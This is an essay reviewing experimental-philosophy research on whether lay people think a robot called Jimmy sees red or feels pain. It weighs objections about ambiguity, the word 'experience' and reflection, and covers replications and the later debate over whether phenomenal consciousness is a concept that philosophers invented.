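Papineau opens the piece that follows "Robot Pains and Corporate Feelings" in the magazine by challenging the whole approach. He points out that philosophers who study consciousness are interested primarily in consciousness itself, not in what people think about it. He asks why it should matter to them that people's views differ, since nobody would expect physicists to get excited because cultures disagree about the origin of the universe.

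Frankish (2022) makes a similar point in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories*. If people refused to believe that an exact physical duplicate of a person could lack consciousness, Frankish thinks this would show only that they conceive of consciousness as physical, and science has often overturned what people believed about nature.

Pigliucci made much the same complaint about Knobe's essay, and Machery and Sytsma could give the same reply, because philosophers of mind also appeal to what everyone supposedly finds obvious. Sytsma and Fischer, in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, quote David Chalmers's claim that "there is nothing that we know more intimately" than conscious experience. If the public's view is no guide to consciousness, philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness cannot cite it as support either.

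Later critics criticized the experiments rather than the magazine essay. Even Sytsma, in his chapter on the history of Jimmy the robot, cites the research papers and not the essay.

### Did people mean only that Jimmy detected red?

The ambiguity objection relies on "see red" having two meanings. In Reuter's account, someone sees red in the informational sense if they can use visual information to tell red things from things of other colours. To see red in the phenomenal sense, they must also have a visual experience of red. People can therefore consistently say that Jimmy sees red in the informational sense and deny that it has any experience.

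This would explain why philosophers and lay people disagreed. Philosophers use "seeing red" as a stock example of an experience, so they would take the question to be about experience, while lay people might think only of Jimmy picking out the right box. "Feel pain" is harder to read as merely registering information, since few people would say that a car feels pain when a warning light comes on.

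The averages from 2010 are consistent with this explanation. On the seven-point scale, lay people averaged 5.15 for Jimmy seeing red and 2.54 for Jimmy feeling pain. The philosophers' average for seeing red was 3.48, only about half a point below "not sure", so they may have been divided or uncertain.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said the robot, Jimmy, "saw" colour because the survey gave them no other way to credit him with processing information about it. They told a version of the story with a green box and let participants choose any number of five statements, including that Jimmy "detected green" and that he "saw green". Only 28 percent (7 of 25) chose "Jimmy saw green", compared with 57 percent (16 of 28) for the same statement about the human, Timmy.

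Timmy is a normal human who has just picked out the green box, yet more than four in ten participants did not say that he saw green, and half did not say that he detected it. Sytsma concluded that something about the list of statements discouraged these answers. "Saw green" and "detected green" named only a colour, while the other statements named a box. The statements also appeared in a fixed order, with "detected" first, and participants may have suspected that at least one was wrong.

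Sytsma repeated the test with a blue box, then changed the list step by step. The participant counts below include those who read about Timmy.

| Test | Participants | Statement about seeing | Was "detected" on the list? | Share choosing it for Jimmy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | 53 | "saw green" | Yes, before "saw" | 28% |
| Sytsma's repeat | 90 | "saw blue" | Yes, before "saw" | 42% |
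| New wording | 100 | "saw the blue box" | Yes, before "saw" | Just over half |
| New order | 85 | "saw the blue box" | Yes, after "saw" | A larger majority |
| "Detected" removed | 127 | "saw the blue box" | No | Larger again |

In the repeat, 67.5 percent said Timmy saw blue. The rise from 28 to 42 percent for Jimmy could easily be due to chance. Only the last test had a majority for Jimmy clearly larger than chance would produce. Together, the tests make it likely that the wording of the list lowered the original figure.

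They do less to answer the objection itself. "Saw the blue box" is easier to read informationally than "saw blue", since it can mean just that Jimmy found the box by sight. Removing "detected" also took away the alternative that Fiala, Arico and Nichols had deliberately added, although "identified" and "located" remained. The test with the new order is better evidence for Sytsma, because "detected" was available and people chose "saw" about as often.

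Sytsma also draws on the explanations participants gave for their answers in the original study. If many of them had said "saw" only to give Jimmy credit for sorting colours, many should have written that, but they did not.

But Sytsma also suggests that people may treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms here and therefore choose only one of them. This would explain the low figures for Timmy, but it helps the critics, who say that "see" meant only "detect". Sytsma's best answer is the naive account, on which people think of colours as belonging to objects. If that is right, lay people think of Jimmy as seeing the blue that is on the box, and do not choose between the informational and phenomenal readings of "see".

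### The word "experience"

A more direct test is to replace "see" with a word that philosophers use for phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Ozdemir did this in *No Problem* (2019), a cross-cultural study that extended the 2010 experiment. They kept the original questions and added versions that asked whether Jimmy or Timmy experienced red or pain. Lay people tended to say that Jimmy experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain. Reuter notes that the average for "experience red" did not differ significantly from that for "see red".

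Chalmers admitted that this surprised him, because he had thought the two phrases were further apart. He still believes that "experience" has an ordinary phenomenal sense. He replied that most words in this area have several meanings, so people could have the concept without a single word that always expresses it. According to Wyrwa, Chalmers also argued that people might have separate concepts of how pain feels and how red looks without a general concept that covers both.

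Sytsma and Fischer then randomly sampled 600 uses of "experience" and "experiences" from non-academic American English, general academic writing and philosophy journals, and classified each by its meaning. In non-academic writing, the words mostly referred to knowledge and how people acquire it, or to public events, as when someone calls a water birth "a great experience". They almost never referred to mental states, a use that predominated only in the philosophy of mind.

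If ordinary people seldom use "experience" for a state of mind, that is a problem for anyone who thinks it is the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. It is also a problem for the "experience red" test, because asking whether Jimmy experienced red is then a poor way to make people think about a state of mind. Sytsma and Fischer found a dictionary sense of the verb that applies to inanimate things, as in "Holland often experiences a degree of cold". People may have understood the question about Jimmy in that sense.

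A survey that asks outright whether a robot or a chatbot is conscious has much the same difficulty. Reuter searched a database of tens of thousands of conversations involving children and adolescents and found one use of "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story in which a dog checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious. "Hurt" appeared 4,348 times. Adults do use "conscious", but often to mean awake.

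### Explaining the idea to people first

Anthony Peressini thought that asking whether a robot sees red may only make sense to people who already regard the robot as something that can have experiences. In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), he therefore separated the question of whether a thing is an "experiencer" at all from the question of whether a particular mental state is an experience.

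In his instructions, Peressini described beings with experiences as having an "inner life" and told participants that there is "something it is like to be each of us". He contrasted them with burglar alarms and bread machines, which can monitor their surroundings and respond at the right times, though there is nothing it is like to be one. He concluded that people do have a notion of the qualities of experience but, unlike many philosophers, think of these qualities as physical.

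Wyrwa objects that Peressini taught participants the distinction he wanted to study, so their answers show how they use a new concept, not what they thought beforehand. That is right, but if people can learn the idea from a paragraph about bread machines, it cannot be very alien to them. This counts against any claim that lay people cannot think about phenomenal consciousness.

The 2010 paper's argument did not depend on such a strong claim. Sytsma argues in the abstract of his reply that Peressini's data do not undermine the original conclusion. Peressini concluded that the standard philosophical conception differs from the ordinary one, so he agrees with Sytsma and Machery on that point.

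Michelle Liu developed the worry about language further in 2021, arguing that the everyday word "pain" is polysemous, meaning it has several related senses. Speakers move between such senses without noticing, as they do with the mouth of a river and the mouth of a child. "See" seems likely to be polysemous too. Survey answers may then reflect whichever sense the story suggests, even though the same people could also use the word in its other senses.

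Liu (2023), in *X-Phi and the challenge from ad hoc concepts*, adds an argument about concepts that listeners work out on the spot. If someone says John is "such a gibbon" as he swings on the monkey bars, listeners form a broader concept that covers anyone who swings well, rather than concluding that John is an ape. Liu thinks the philosophers' concept of "what it's like" began in a similar way, except that it is narrower than the ordinary one. "The Chancellor has no idea what it is like being poor" is about how poverty affects people, whereas Nagel and his successors use the phrase for something more specific. Lay people asked about a robot without that philosophical context may never form the philosophers' concept, though they easily could.

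Liu's argument is a good reason not to infer from the surveys that lay people cannot grasp the concept of phenomenal consciousness. However, it also supports Machery and Sytsma on one point. Philosophers who say that everyone already accepts phenomenal consciousness assume that the concept is an established part of common sense, but a concept that people form only when a philosophical discussion prompts them is not.

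### Would people change their minds if they thought harder?

Brian Talbot raised a different objection in 2012. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Talbot argued that the answers about Jimmy came from the fast kind, and that only considered answers could bear on the hard problem.

Sytsma and Machery replied with three studies. In one, participants read about Jimmy and the blue box and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers. Most participants said that Jimmy saw blue, and their answers did not correlate with their test scores.

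In another study, participants took the test first, to put those inclined to reflect in the right frame of mind. Most of those who got at least one question right still said that Jimmy saw blue. In the remaining study, participants read a very poor printout of the story, because earlier research had suggested that people think more carefully about text that is hard to read. Most again said that Jimmy saw blue.

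These results make it unlikely that people said "saw" out of carelessness. It is less clear that they answer Talbot's objection, since catching a slip in arithmetic is not much like reflecting on one's own experience. The studies were also about seeing, so they don't show whether careful thought would change people's answers about pain. Talbot (2012) responded in *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the "hard problem" of consciousness*.

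Fiala, Arico and Nichols made nearly the opposite complaint. In their view, people thinking fast classify a thing as an agent if it has a face, moves in a distinctive way or interacts with its surroundings, and this inclines them to credit it with many kinds of mental states, including pain. Jimmy, a robot, moves and interacts, so people should be somewhat inclined to say that it feels pain. They explained why people denied this by supposing that they had stopped to reflect and remembered that robots have no feelings.

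Talbot thought the participants had reflected too little, while Fiala and his colleagues thought they had reflected enough to override their first reaction. Sytsma argues that his conclusion holds either way. If people thinking fast attribute every kind of mental state to anything that seems to be an agent, they aren't drawing the philosophers' distinction. If the survey answers came from slow thinking, people don't draw it when they think slowly either.

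### Replications and broader surveys

The basic finding has held up well. Researchers in the XPhi Replicability Project repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy, including the 2010 experiment, and lay people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Ozdemir also found the same contrast between seeing red and feeling pain. Researchers still disagree about what the finding means.

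In larger surveys that do not use Jimmy, seeing and pain also fall into different groups. In 2017 Kara Weisman and colleagues asked each participant to rate one thing, such as a beetle or a robot, on its capacity for many mental states. The ratings fell into three clusters: pain, hunger and fear; pride and embarrassment; and seeing, remembering and choosing. Bertram Malle found roughly the same three in 2019. A two-way division into phenomenal and non-phenomenal states would not predict this, although Reuter suggests that emotions might form a cluster of their own because they involve both feeling and thoughts about the world.

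Reuter also notes a result that favours the critics. In surveys, people group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with states such as pain. A dreamer who sees a red box has no red box in front of them, so anyone thinking about the dream has to think about what is happening in the dreamer. People may therefore recognise that colours can be part of an inner experience, but think of them that way only when there is no coloured object to think about. A useful addition to the original experiment would be to ask people whether Jimmy could dream in red.

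Wyrwa himself objects that researchers have tested too few kinds of mental state. Pain and seeing red share features other than phenomenal consciousness. For example, both happen automatically and carry information that may matter for survival. To find out whether people have a general concept of phenomenal consciousness, Wyrwa would ask them about every kind of state that philosophers count as phenomenal, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, and also about mental states that are not phenomenal. None of the sixteen papers he reviewed covered the full range.

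That is a fair demand of anyone who claims that lay people lack the concept altogether, but it is too strict to defend the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious. Philosophers chose pain and seeing red as their standard examples because they thought everyone would see what the two have in common. If people don't see it there, adding mental images and thoughts to the examples is unlikely to help.

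Two other studies addressed the hard problem more directly. In 2018 Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo had people judge whether science would someday fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less likely people were to think science would fully explain it. Díaz asked in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021) whether activity in a particular part of the brain fully explains the properties of pain, and 81 percent of participants thought it did. The results point in different directions, but the questions also differ, since a person can doubt that science will ever explain love and still accept that activity in a particular part of the brain explains a toothache.

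In "The Two Sources of Moral Standing" (2012), Sytsma and Machery asked what makes people think that how we treat a being matters morally. They proposed that people rely on two separate cues, the being's capacity to feel pleasure and pain and the complexity of its thought and way of life. Their examples included monkeys, metallic slugs and the robot Jimmy, with and without the face on a monitor. If they are right, people who say that Jimmy sees but feels no pain are denying it one of the two traits that prompt moral concern.

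### The case to the public

Machery defended his view to a general audience in a debate with Liu, *Is the 'Hard Problem of Consciousness' Nonsense Invented by Philosophers?*, on Mind Chat, a podcast hosted by Frankish and Philip Goff. The episode came out in mid-February 2023, according to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post of 18 February, *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* According to the episode description, Machery holds that academic philosophers invented the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that people who haven't encountered their ideas don't share Chalmers's sense that there is a problem. Liu suggested that Machery and others may be overlooking how many senses ordinary words have.

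This is a much stronger claim than the "cast doubt" in the magazine essay's abstract. The later studies support a firmer statement than the abstract's, because the contrast between red and pain has proved reliable. But they don't show that philosophers invented the concept. Liu's and Peressini's arguments leave open that people have it, or something close to it, and seldom use it when they talk about robots.

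In *There is no common sense about consciousness*, an article for the website IAI TV, Sytsma argues that people without training in analytic philosophy do not find it obvious that experience acquaints them with qualities wholly inside the mind. He warns philosophers against appealing to "common sense" to defend theories such as dualism and panpsychism. The warning is sound, but the title goes too far. Large majorities in his own surveys agreed that there can be a pain in a person's foot that the person doesn't feel, which looks like a common-sense view, though not the one most philosophers expected.
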